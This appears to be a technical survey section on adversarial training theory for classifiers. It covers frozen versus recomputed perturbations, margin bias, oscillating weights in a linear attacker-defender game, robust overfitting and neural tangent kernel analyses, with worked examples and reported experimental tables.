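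A two-point dataset shows how freezing the perturbations affects the direction of the learned weights. Let the inputs be $(2,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-2,-1)$ with label $-1$, and let the $\ell_2$ budget be 1. Multiplying each input by its label gives $z=(2,1)$ for both points, so the maximum-margin direction is $(2,1)$ and the margin is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. Suppose the initial weights point along $(1,0)$. The worst perturbation for these weights is $-y\,(1,0)$, which moves the inputs to $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. If we freeze this perturbation, every later gradient points along $(1,1)$, and the weights eventually point that way too.

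With fresh perturbations, gradient flow on the exponential loss moves the weights in the direction

$$z-\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The part of $w$ along $z$ keeps growing, because $\sqrt5>1$. The part at right angles to $z$ shrinks toward zero, because $z$ contributes nothing to it and the second term always opposes it, so the direction of $w$ converges to that of $(2,1)$.

Freezing does little harm in this case. The direction is off by about 18 degrees and the margin is 2.12 instead of 2.24, so the classifier still withstands every perturbation within the budget. If the budget is doubled to 2, the frozen perturbation moves the inputs to $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the weights end up pointing along $(0,1)$. The loss on the altered data still goes to zero, but the margin on the clean inputs is 1, half the budget, so the classifier no longer withstands every perturbation within it. Fresh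 perturbations still lead to $(2,1)$ and a margin of 2.24.

### Deep homogeneous networks

Lyu and Zhu, in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, extend these margin results to deep networks. They first study deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. On separable data, the product of the matrices converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier of the original dataset, as in the one-layer case.

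Their second result covers nonlinear networks that are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by $a>0$ multiplies the output by a power of $a$:

$$f(x;a\theta)=a^L f(x;\theta).$$

Fully connected ReLU networks without biases have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. As in the linear case, the weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge. The natural margin is therefore the smallest value of $y\,f(x;\theta)$ over the training set, divided by $\|\theta\|^L$ so that scaling the weights does not change it.

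For adversarial examples this normalisation works only if the perturbation doesn't depend on the scale of the weights either. A perturbation is scale-invariant if $\delta(a\theta)=\delta(\theta)$ for every $a>0$. In that case

$$f\big(x+\delta(a\theta);\,a\theta\big)=a^L f\big(x+\delta(\theta);\,\theta\big),$$

so the perturbed output is homogeneous as well, and the margin on perturbed inputs depends only on the direction of the weights. FGSM qualifies because scaling the weights multiplies the input gradient by a positive number, which the sign function discards. The fast gradient method (FGM), its $\ell_2$ counterpart, divides the gradient by its length, with the same effect. *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* (2023) includes proofs for FGM and for PGD under both norms, and uses them to extend the result to networks built from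 tensor products. A raw gradient step, with no sign or normalisation, would not qualify. Under the exponential loss it would fade away as the weights grew and the network became more confident.

Lyu and Zhu show that, for scale-invariant attacks, the limiting direction of gradient flow satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin on adversarial examples. The KKT conditions are first-order conditions that a constrained optimum must meet, just as the gradient must be zero at an unconstrained optimum.

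A fixed perturbation is scale-invariant because it doesn't depend on the weights. The earlier theory of ordinary training therefore applies directly and gives KKT conditions for the margin on the stored, altered inputs. With fresh perturbations, the conditions refer to the examples that the attack generates at the limiting weights. For the two-point dataset, the solutions to these two problems were $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$.

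For nonlinear networks, both results are weaker than they may sound. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that in many cases a KKT point of the ordinary margin problem isn't even a local optimum. A large margin in this sense also need not make a network robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identify datasets on which *every* two-layer ReLU network satisfying the ordinary KKT conditions is vulnerable to small $\ell_2$ perturbations, even though robust networks can classify the same data correctly. The margin of a linear classifier is the distance from the nearest input to the boundary, but in a deep network it is an output divided by a power of the weights' length, and the distance to the boundary can be much smaller.

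## A linear game in which fresh perturbations make the weights oscillate

In the linear models above, a fresh perturbation kept the weight of a weak feature near zero, because the attack reversed as soon as the weight changed sign. This works only if the weights change only slightly between attacks. If the model trains to completion on each set of perturbed inputs before the next attack, the weight can jump far past zero every time. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies this case as a game between an attacker who chooses perturbations and a defender who chooses weights. It proves that the weights may never converge, even though the game has an equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

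### The rules of the game

Each input has $d$ features and a label $y=\pm1$. Given the label, the features are independent and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$, so the two classes have opposite means. The distributions can otherwise have any shape.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, a feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because a perturbation can then cancel or reverse its mean. Only the means matter in this definition, so a feature whose class means are $2.1\varepsilon$ apart counts as robust even if a perturbation can make the two classes overlap almost completely.

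The players compete over the hinge loss with a penalty on the weights:

$$U(\delta,w)=\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta(x,y))\big)\big]+\frac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2.$$

The hinge loss is zero for an example with $y\,w\cdot x\ge1$ and increases linearly as $y\,w\cdot x$ falls below 1. In each round the attacker picks the $\delta$ that maximises $U$ at the defender's last weights, and then the defender picks the $w$ that minimises $U$ for that $\delta$. Because the defender refits completely before the attacker moves again, the refresh interval is the number of weight updates in a complete refit.

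As before, the attacker's best move against a linear classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is

$$\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

The input $x$ does not appear in the formula. All inputs of a class get the same perturbation, and the attack moves the whole class toward the other one. (For an example that keeps zero loss even under this attack, every allowed perturbation is equally good. Balcan and colleagues assume that the attacker uses the formula anyway.)

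### Why the weight changes sign

Suppose a non-robust feature has a positive weight after some round. The next attack subtracts $y\varepsilon$ from the feature, so the mean of $y\,x_i$ falls from $\mu_i$ to $m=\mu_i-\varepsilon$, which is zero or negative. The refitted weight therefore cannot be positive.

To see why, suppose it is, and call it $v_i$. Write $x_i'$ for the perturbed feature and $M$ for what the other features contribute to $y\,v\cdot x'$. Since the attack depends only on the label, the features are still independent given the label. The hinge loss is convex, so by Jensen's inequality we can replace $y\,x_i'$ with its mean $m$ without raising the average loss:

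$$\mathbb E\max(0,1-M-v_i\,y\,x_i')\;\ge\;\mathbb E\max(0,1-M-v_i m)\;\ge\;\mathbb E\max(0,1-M).$$

The second step holds because $-v_im\ge0$. The last expression is the loss with $v_i$ set to zero. This change would therefore lower the penalty without raising the hinge loss, so a positive $v_i$ was not the best response. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that a negative weight cannot stay negative.

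It follows that each non-robust weight moves by at least its own size in every round:

$$\|w^{(t+1)}-w^{(t)}\|_2^2\;\ge\sum_{i\ \text{non-robust}}\big(w_i^{(t)}\big)^2.$$

The weights can converge only if the non-robust ones fade to zero. Balcan and colleagues rule this out for a family of datasets in which one feature equals the label with probability $p$ and many others are weakly informative, with $0<\mu_j<\varepsilon/2$. If there are enough weak features and $\lambda$ is large enough, the weak features hold at least the fraction

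$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\sum_j(\mu_j+\varepsilon)^2}$$

of the squared length of $w$ in every round. The length itself also stays above a positive bound, so the weights cannot converge.

The simplified version of the theorem requires $\lambda > 2$ whenever $p$ is at least one half. The synthetic experiment below uses $\lambda=0.01$, which fails the condition in both the simplified and full versions, so the proof of non-convergence does not cover it. The sign-flip result needs no such condition.

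### One feature, three kinds of perturbation

The game has a single feature, which equals $0.01$ when the label is $+1$ and $-0.01$ when it is $-1$, with $\varepsilon=0.02$ and $\lambda=0.01$. If a perturbation moves the mean of $y\,x$ to $m$, the objective is $1-mw+\tfrac\lambda2w^2$ when $mw<1$, and refitting gives $w=m/\lambda=100m$. Clean training has $m=0.01$, so it gives $w=1$.

The attack on this weight subtracts $0.02y$, which moves the mean to $-0.01$. If we compute the attack once and freeze it, the refit gives $w=-1$, and every later refit gives the same weight. This classifier classifies all the altered inputs correctly but misclassifies all the clean ones.

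If we recompute the attack after each refit, the attack on the weight $-1$ is a perturbation of $+0.02y$. This raises the mean to $0.03$, so the next weight is $3$. The attack on $3$ is the same as the attack on $1$, so the weight returns to $-1$ and then keeps alternating between $-1$ and $3$. The average of these two weights is $1$, which is the weight learned with no defence.

Now hold the perturbation $-0.01y$ fixed, which is only half the budget. The mean becomes zero, and so does the weight.

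| Perturbation used in training | Weight after successive refits | Robust hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.01 |
| Attack on the clean model, frozen | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1.03 |
| Attack recomputed after every refit | −1, 3, −1, 3 | 1.03 |
| −0.01y, fixed | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |

A linear model can learn nothing from the feature when it is shifted by its own mean, but a shift by the full budget makes the feature informative again, with its meaning reversed.

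With alternating play, the weight would not stay at zero even if it started there. Since $\mathrm{sign}(0)=0$, the attack formula gives no perturbation, and the next refit returns the weight to $1$.

### The equilibrium perturbation

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. Balcan and colleagues construct one by shifting each robust feature by $\varepsilon$ toward the opposite class and each non-robust feature by $-y\mu_j$. On the shifted data the non-robust features have mean zero, so the defender gives them zero weight. The attacker then cannot do better, because perturbing a feature with zero weight does no harm and the robust features already have their worst perturbation.

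Any other equilibrium has the same weights. If $(\delta_u,u)$ and $(\delta_v,v)$ are both equilibria, then

$$U(\delta_v,u)\le U(\delta_u,u)\le U(\delta_u,v)\le U(\delta_v,v)\le U(\delta_v,u).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. Both $u$ and $v$ are therefore best responses to $\delta_u$, and the penalty makes the best response unique.

The equilibrium weights $w^*$ also minimise the penalised robust loss, since for every $w$

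$$\max_\delta U(\delta,w^*)=U(\delta^*,w^*)\le U(\delta^*,w)\le\max_\delta U(\delta,w).$$

In this game, ordinary training on the fixed perturbation $\delta^*$ ends at the robust classifier, because the two sides of the max-min inequality are equal and the best response to $\delta^*$ is unique.

Finding $\delta^*$ is difficult because it requires knowing which features are non-robust and what their means are, and errors in $\delta^*$ directly cause errors in the weights. In the one-feature example, a fixed perturbation that is off by $0.001$ leaves a weight of $0.1$ or $-0.1$. In the game, one could estimate $\mu_i$ by averaging $y\,x_i$ over the data, but one could then delete the non-robust features instead. An image classifier learns its features during training, so nobody knows them beforehand.

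### Putting the formula into the loss

The other way to reach the robust classifier keeps the perturbation tied to the weights. Balcan and colleagues substitute the attack formula into the objective and minimise the result,

$$\min_w\ \mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\frac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2,$$

which they call optimal adversarial training. The objective is convex, and Balcan and colleagues prove that its solution puts zero weight on every non-robust feature. They need only the assumptions about means and independence for this.

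For the single feature the objective is

$$1-0.01w+0.02|w|+0.005w^2.$$

Its slope is $0.01$ just to the right of zero and $-0.03$ just to the left, so the minimum is at zero. The alternating defender minimises the same function with $0.02|w|$ replaced by $0.02\,s\,w$, where $s$ is the sign of the previous weight. The two terms are equal as long as the new weight has the same sign as the previous one. Once the weight crosses zero, $|w|$ starts to rise while $s\,w$ keeps falling, so the refit produces a large weight of the opposite sign.

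### Experiments with full refits

Balcan and colleagues first compared the two methods on synthetic data. One feature matched the label $y$ with probability $0.7$, and each of 2,000 weak Gaussian features had mean $0.01y$ and standard deviation $0.01$. The budget was $0.02$. They trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 1,000. The optimiser was Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients.

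| Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | 100% | 0% |
| Formula substituted into the loss | 70% | 70% |

These figures are roughly what the construction should produce. The sum of the weak features is about $20y$ with a standard deviation of only $0.45$, so a classifier that uses them all is almost never wrong on clean data. An attack can shift this sum by 40 and reverse the prediction every time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 70% of the time, and a perturbation of $0.02$ cannot change its prediction.

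The size of the weight changes between rounds kept fluctuating under the alternating method and was steadier under the other. After 50 rounds, the positive weights on the weak features were larger in magnitude than the negative ones, which Balcan and colleagues connect to the perfect clean accuracy. The one-feature example shows where this asymmetry comes from, since its weight alternates between $3$ and $-1$.

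They also trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on MNIST, with 8,000 training images and five gradient steps per round for both methods. At a budget of $64/255$, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% with the substituted formula and 20% with alternation. The change in the weights per round fluctuated around 0.3 with alternation, almost three times the change with the substituted formula. At $96/255$, robust accuracy was about 50% with the substituted formula and 0% with alternation, and at $128/255$ it was zero with both.

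### One gradient step per attack

The experiment most relevant to ordinary adversarial training varied the number of gradient steps per round on MNIST. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. The alternating method's accuracy fell by 10% with two steps and by almost 20% with three, while the substituted formula's accuracy rose slightly with more steps.

When the weights take only one step on each set of perturbations, the two methods are the same algorithm, though Balcan and colleagues call their similarity surprising. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the substituted loss is the ordinary gradient at the perturbed inputs, so the two methods would make identical updates on the same batches. If a weight changes sign after the first step, a second step on the same perturbations no longer follows the gradient of the robust loss.

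We can see how the oscillation grows in the one-feature example. With $k$ gradient steps of learning rate $\eta$ between attacks, the weight covers a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$ of the distance to the full refit. Once it has crossed zero, it stays between $-1$ and $3$ times that fraction. For $\eta=0.1$ this gives:

| Gradient steps per attack | Range of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.001 to 0.003 |
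| 3 | −0.003 to 0.009 |
| 1,000 | −0.63 to 1.90 |
| Full refit | −1 to 3 |

So recomputing the attack doesn't by itself cause large oscillations. They come from moving the weights a long way while the attack stays fixed.

The range after three steps is still tiny here, whereas two or three steps did considerable damage on MNIST. Adam may partly explain the difference, because it can move a weight by roughly the learning rate, $0.01$, even when the gradient is small. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if every weight overshoots by $0.01$, an attack with a budget of $64/255$ can lower $y\,w\cdot x$ by about 2 more than before. That is twice the margin at which the hinge loss reaches zero.

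Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, found a similar contrast between refits and gradient steps on linearly separable data under an $\ell_2$ budget. In their version, the refit may return *any* linear classifier that separates the clean inputs and all the adversarial examples made so far. With just two training points and clean margin $\gamma$, such refits can keep the margin at or below a target $\tau$, for any $\tau$ up to the budget, for as many as

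$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\tau^2}{(\gamma+\tau)^2}\right)$$

rounds, where $c$ is a constant. The reason is different from the one in the game. Many classifiers separate the accumulated examples, and in the worst case the refit returns a poor one each time. With one gradient step on the logistic loss per attack, the number of steps needed to reach a margin equal to the budget is only polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$.

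Gradient steps also work under the game's $\ell_\infty$ budget, at least for logistic regression. Li and colleagues proved convergence to the robust maximum-margin direction, but only for step sizes of order $e^{-\Theta(\sqrt d)}$, which are tiny in high dimensions. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* extends the result to larger steps.

### From the game to ordinary adversarial training

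The theorem about best responses does not show that standard PGD training oscillates, because that training makes only one weight update per attack. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their players find exact optima, which PGD and stochastic gradient descent usually do not find. The theorem is more relevant to methods that make many updates between attacks, such as training repeatedly on stored adversarial examples.

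Even a long refresh interval may do little harm if the worst perturbation changes slowly. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that perturbations of the same training example were similar in successive epochs, and proposes recomputing them only every few epochs. In the linear game, however, the perturbation of a non-robust feature reverses from one round to the next.

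Xu, Li and colleagues object in *AT-Field* that the result is hard to transfer to deep classifiers because their features are not independent. The sign-flip proof does depend on independence. If two features share noise, a linear model may give one of them a weight opposite in sign to its mean to cancel the noise in the other. Xu and colleagues propose another source of cycling in deep networks. An adversarial example can have nearly the same internal features as a clean image from a different class, so an update on one batch can undo an update on another. Their method puts such pairs in the same batch, and on CIFAR-10 it beat the best competing method by 0.8 percentage points against 50-step PGD.

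The linear analysis in *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) doesn't cover refits that are free to overshoot, so it doesn't contradict the oscillation result, although it appears to. Zhang, Guo and colleagues study Gaussian features with two different means and allow each class its own perturbation budget. If both budgets lie between the two means, they find that the weights of non-robust features never rise from one iteration to the next, and those of robust features never fall. But they assume from the start that $\|w\|_2=1$ and that all weights are nonnegative, so no weight can cross zero and the sign of the attack can't change. Their proof also changes one weight at a time, although the fixed norm ties the weights together.

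Their general bound on the final robust loss includes a term for how far the perturbed data move between iterations. This term is relevant to oscillation because, in the game, every feature whose weight flips sign moves by $2\varepsilon$ per round.

Something like the sign flip seems to happen in deep networks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, studied robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on test images. On CIFAR-10 it appeared whenever they lowered the learning rate, but not when they kept it constant. In their explanation, an attack that makes a picture of a cat look like a dog to the network adds non-robust dog features. The label is still "cat", so a network that fits the example closely enough learns that these features indicate a cat. An attacker can then make the network mistake a dog for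 a cat at test time by adding more dog features.

Their measurements fit this account. They collected adversarial examples that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions on them. At a constant learning rate, the later versions classified fewer than 25% of these examples correctly, but after the rate was cut, they classified most of them correctly. If the network had often mistaken class A for class B in training before the cut, it tended afterwards to mistake B for A on test images.

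As in the linear game, the model learns the reversed meaning of a non-robust feature from perturbed training data, but the trigger is different. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot in the game, whereas the reversal in these networks followed a reduction in the learning rate, with the attack still recomputed at every update.

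## Very wide networks: a closed-form solution from frozen input gradients

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, propose an explanation of robust overfitting that does not involve the learning rate. They study fully connected deep networks in the limit of infinite width, where a formula can describe all of training. The formula predicts that the effect of adversarial training eventually disappears, leaving the network that ordinary training would have produced. To obtain it, they freeze the gradients that the attack uses, but the perturbation still changes during training.

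### Linearisation around the initial weights

In a very wide network each weight contributes little to the output, so training can fit the data while moving every weight only slightly. Near the initial weights $\theta_0$, the output is then almost a straight-line function of the weights:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $f_0$ is the network at initialisation, with a single output for simplicity. The model on the right is linear in the weights, though it can still be nonlinear in $x$.

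The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two such weight gradients:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f_0(x').$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a weight update on one input changes the output on another. In a network of finite width, the kernel changes as the weights change, but in the infinite-width limit it stays constant during ordinary training.

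Let $r_i(t)=f_t(x_i)-y_i$ be the error on training input $i$ at time $t$, and let $\Theta$ without arguments be the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Under the squared loss $\tfrac12r_i^2$, gradient flow moves the weights at the rate $-\sum_i r_i\nabla_\theta f_0(x_i)$. The errors therefore obey

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\Theta\,r,\qquad r(t)=e^{-\Theta t}\,r(0).$$

If $\Theta$ is invertible, the prediction on any input $x$ is

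$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta t}\big)\,r(0),$$

where $\Theta(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. As $t\to\infty$ the exponential vanishes, and the network fits every training label exactly.

For fixed perturbations, the same solution holds with $x_i+\delta_i$ in place of $x_i$. With fresh perturbations, the kernel matrix changes over time because its entries depend on the current perturbed inputs.

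### How Fu and Wang simplify the attack

Their first change is to drop the budget. The search for a perturbation starts at the clean input and follows the input gradient of the loss for a set search time $S$:

$$\frac{dx_s}{ds}=\alpha_i(t)\,\big(f_t(x_s)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_x f_t(x_s),\qquad x_0=x_i.$$

No boundary stops the search. The rate $\alpha_i(t)$ controls its strength, and it may differ between examples and vary over training.

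In the linearised model, they then replace $\nabla_xf_t(x_s)$ with $g_i=\nabla_xf_0(x_i)$, the input gradient at the initial weights and the clean input. Their motivation is that a network nearly linear in its weights should also be nearly linear under small changes to its input. Write $K_i=\|g_i\|^2$, which Fu and Wang call the adversarial regularization kernel (for several outputs it is a small matrix). With the gradient frozen, the error grows exponentially during the search and ends up multiplied by

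$$A_i(t)=e^{\alpha_i(t)K_iS}.$$

The perturbation that produces this growth is

$$\delta_i(t)=\frac{A_i(t)-1}{K_i}\;r_i(t)\,g_i.$$

The perturbation always lies along $g_i$, but its sign and length depend on the current error. If the network has several outputs, each has its own frozen gradient, and the perturbation is a combination of these gradients that can change as the errors change.

The linearised weight update contains one more simplification. It uses the error at the perturbed input but the weight gradient at the *clean* input:

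$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_iA_i(t)\,r_i(t)\,\nabla_\theta f_0(x_i).$$

| Quantity | During training |
|---|---|
| Weight gradient | Fixed, at the initial weights and clean inputs |
| Input gradient | Fixed, at the initial weights and clean inputs |
| Strength of the search, $\alpha_i(t)$ | May follow any continuous schedule |
| Error that drives the search | Current |
| Perturbation, for a single output | Stays on a fixed line, with changing sign and length |

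The perturbation is therefore freshly computed but always lies along a fixed line. It also shrinks to zero as the error does, unlike an ordinary worst-case attack under a norm budget, which keeps its full length.

A rising $\alpha_i(t)$ could compensate for a while. Suppose there is one training example with $\Theta=K=1$ and an initial error of size 1, and the perturbation keeps a length of 0.5. The error then shrinks at the rate $|r|+0.5$ and reaches zero at $t=\ln 3\approx1.1$. At that moment $\alpha$ would have to be infinite, which the theory does not allow.

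### The closed form and a one-example case

With these simplifications the errors obey $dr/dt=-\Theta A(t)\,r$, where $A(t)$ is the diagonal matrix of the factors $A_i(t)$. Fu and Wang's solution is

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta\,\Xi(t)}\big)\,r(0),$$

$$\Xi(t)=\mathrm{diag}\Big(\int_0^tA_1(\tau)\,d\tau,\;\dots,\;\int_0^tA_n(\tau)\,d\tau\Big).$$

The only difference from the standard solution is that $\Xi(t)$ replaces $t$. Each training example then has its own effective training time, which increases faster the more the attack magnifies that example's error.

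For a single example, take $\Theta=K=1$, label 1, initial output 0 and $\alpha S=\ln3$, so that the attack triples the error. Then $\Xi(t)=3t$, and the output on the clean input is

$$f_t=1-e^{-3t},$$

compared with $1-e^{-t}$ for ordinary training. At $t=0$ the attack has length 2 and moves the output from 0 to $-2$. At $t=1$ the clean output is 0.95, the attack has length 0.10, and the output under attack is 0.85. Ordinary training reaches the same network at $t=3$. In this case adversarial training has simply made training three times as fast.

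The same happens with many examples if all the $A_i(t)$ are equal. $\Xi(t)$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and adversarial training passes through exactly the same functions as ordinary training. For example, in the infinite-width formula for fully connected networks, $K_i$ depends on an input only through its length, so inputs of equal length attacked with the same $\alpha(t)$ have the same $A_i(t)$. Adversarial training on such inputs gives no more robustness than stopping ordinary training at the right time. Any further benefit must come from differences in $A_i(t)$ between examples.

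When the clocks differ, the closed form needs an extra condition, because the proof divides training into short intervals and merges their matrix exponentials into one. This step is valid only if the matrices commute, which they do if each $\alpha_i$ is constant in time or, more generally, if the factors $A_i$ keep the same ratios to one another.

Without this, the formula is an approximation. For example, suppose two examples have a kernel matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and the factors are $(2,1)$ for one unit of time and $(1,2)$ for the next. If the errors start at $(1,0)$, the differential equation gives final errors of about $(0.145,-0.070)$, while the closed form gives $(0.117,-0.106)$.

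### Degeneration to the standard solution

As training continues, every entry of $\Xi(t)$ grows without limit, so the exponential vanishes and leaves the solution that ordinary training reaches as $t\to\infty$. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and believe it is the main cause of robust overfitting. Early in training, $\Xi(t)$ influences which examples the network has fitted and how closely, but it no longer matters once the network has fitted all of them. This would also explain why stopping early preserves robustness.

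Fu and Wang's main derivation assumes that the perturbations are small enough for a certain matrix to stay positive definite. Within the linearised model, a shorter argument avoids both this assumption and the problem with the exponentials. Let $V=r^\top\Theta^{-1}r$. Then

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-2\sum_iA_i(t)\,r_i^2\;\le\;-2\sum_ir_i^2,$$

because an attack never makes $A_i$ smaller than 1. All clean errors therefore go to zero. Meanwhile, the weights only ever move in combinations of the clean gradients $\nabla_\theta f_0(x_i)$. Exactly one point that they can reach in this way fits all the clean labels, and ordinary training ends at that same point.

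This argument works for any attack that keeps the sign of each error and does not reduce its size, including one with a norm budget, so it does not depend on the frozen input gradient. Freezing the input gradient makes the formula possible, but degeneration follows from evaluating the *weight* gradients at clean inputs.

A linear model with two weights shows what that second simplification leaves out. The model is $f=ux_1+vx_2$, its only training input is $(1,0)$ with label 1, and its weights start at $(u,v)=(0,1)$. The weight $v$ doesn't affect the output at the training input, but it makes the output sensitive to the second feature. The attack is one gradient step along the initial input gradient, $\delta=r\,(0,1)$ with $r=u-1$.

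If the input gradient is frozen and the weight gradient is computed at the clean input $(1,0)$, only $u$ can change, and training ends at $(1,1)$ whatever the strength of the attack. If the weight gradient is instead computed at the perturbed input $(1,r)$, with the input gradient still frozen, then $dv/du=r=u-1$, so $v$ falls by one half while $u$ rises from 0 to 1.

| Training | Final weights |
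|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 1) |
| Frozen input gradient, weight gradient at the clean input | (1, 1) |
| Frozen input gradient, weight gradient at the perturbed input | (1, 0.5) |
| Fresh worst-case perturbation, $\ell_2$ budget below 1 | (1, 0) |

In the last row, the robust loss is $(|u-1|+\varepsilon\sqrt{u^2+v^2})^2$, which is smallest at $(1,0)$. Adversarial training makes this model robust by shrinking $v$, a weight that the clean input cannot influence.

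### What the width theorem covers

The linearised model uses clean weight gradients, while the full network computes its weight gradients at the perturbed inputs. Fu and Wang prove that the linearised model's output nevertheless approaches the full network's as the network gets wider. The proof requires a smooth activation function, and the errors accumulated during training and during the search must stay bounded.

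However, the proof also takes the number of input features $d$ to infinity. The perturbation's Euclidean length stays bounded while the input's grows like $\sqrt d$, so the perturbation becomes negligible relative to the input. It can still change the output by a fixed amount, because it points along the input gradient, but it no longer affects the weight gradient. Fu and Wang's remark that the theorem also holds for large perturbations is true for any fixed length, but not for a perturbation that grows with the input. An $\ell_\infty$ constraint allows such growth, since changing each of $d$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ gives a perturbation of length $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. In the two-weight example, where the perturbation starts out as long as the input, the discarded term determines the result.

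The theorem also applies only up to a training time $T$ chosen in advance, whereas degeneration concerns the limit of infinite training time. For any $T$, a wide enough network stays close to the linearised model until then, but the required width may increase with $T$. One of the error bounds in the proof grows doubly exponentially in $T$. The theorem therefore does not determine the long-run behaviour of a network of fixed width.

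The closed form also does not explain why robust overfitting depended on a cut in the learning rate in the experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues, because in gradient flow a lower learning rate only slows training.

### Adv-NTK and its baselines

Fu and Wang turned the formula into a training method, Adv-NTK. It works directly with the infinite-width predictor

$$f_\varpi(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta\,\mathrm{diag}(\varpi)}\big)\,y$$

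and treats the diagonal entries $\varpi$ as adjustable numbers, one for each image and class. They built the predictor from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tuned $\varpi$ on PGD perturbations of 2,000 others. For comparison they trained finite networks adversarially on all 12,000 images, and also computed the infinite-width solution of ordinary training at infinite time. The accuracies under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$ were as follows.

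| Network | Adversarial training, finite width | Ordinary training, infinite width | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |
| Convolutional, 5 layers | 11.12% | 1.65% | 23.48% |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.00% | 3.50% | 13.13% |

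Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so adversarial training had failed completely in the deepest finite networks. It did best in the three-layer fully connected network, where it beat Adv-NTK. These figures for finite networks come from the end of training, and Fu and Wang report that Adv-NTK did not beat the best model during adversarial training. They suggest that the non-linearity of finite networks provides extra robustness.

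At a perturbation budget of $4/255$, the ordinary infinite-width solution was less fragile, especially in deep networks. Its accuracy rose from 9.93% with three fully connected layers to 24.43% with ten. Adv-NTK reached 30.91% with ten layers.

Adv-NTK shows that the closed form can describe predictors more robust than the infinite-time one. It gives less evidence about whether adversarial training would find them. The method chooses $\varpi$ by its effect on held-out images, without calculating $\Xi(t)$ from an attack, and the algorithm doesn't force the entries to be positive, although the formula for $\Xi(t)$ would. Some of the gain may also come from stopping at a finite time, which needs only a single stopping time.

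The results give only limited support for degeneration itself. The curves for finite networks usually rise quickly and then decline slowly, as expected with robust overfitting. But the three-layer fully connected network had 26.93% robust accuracy at the end of training, far above the 2.81% of the infinite-width solution without adversarial training.

### Wide networks without frozen input gradients

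The NTK approach can also handle weight gradients at perturbed inputs. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove convergence for deep ReLU networks under almost any attack that depends on the current weights, including attacks that change abruptly when the weights change slightly. The proof relies on projecting the weights back into a small region around their initial values whenever they leave it.

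Within this region the network is nearly linear in its weights, so the loss on any given set of perturbed inputs is nearly convex. Gao and colleagues then treat each step of training as a round of online learning, in which an opponent chooses a new loss function every time. Standard results for such games bound the learner's average loss by that of any single choice of weights, plus a small error. If we compare with the most robust weights in the region, every perturbation within the budget costs them at most their robust loss. It follows that at some step

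$$\text{loss under the training attack}\;\le\;\text{lowest robust loss in the region}+\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Nobody has to predict how the perturbation will move.

The theorem does not establish which weights training finds or how robustness changes along the way. Its guarantee covers only the attack used in training and only the best step of the run. The required width is also very large, growing like $R^9H^{16}/\nu^7$ for $H$ layers and a region of radius $R$. Gao and colleagues also show that a sufficiently wide network has robust weights close to its initial ones, although the width needed for this is in general exponential in the input dimension. So adversarial training can reach a low loss under attack even when networks are nearly linear in their weights, whereas the standard solution, which only has to fit the clean inputs, has no such guarantee.

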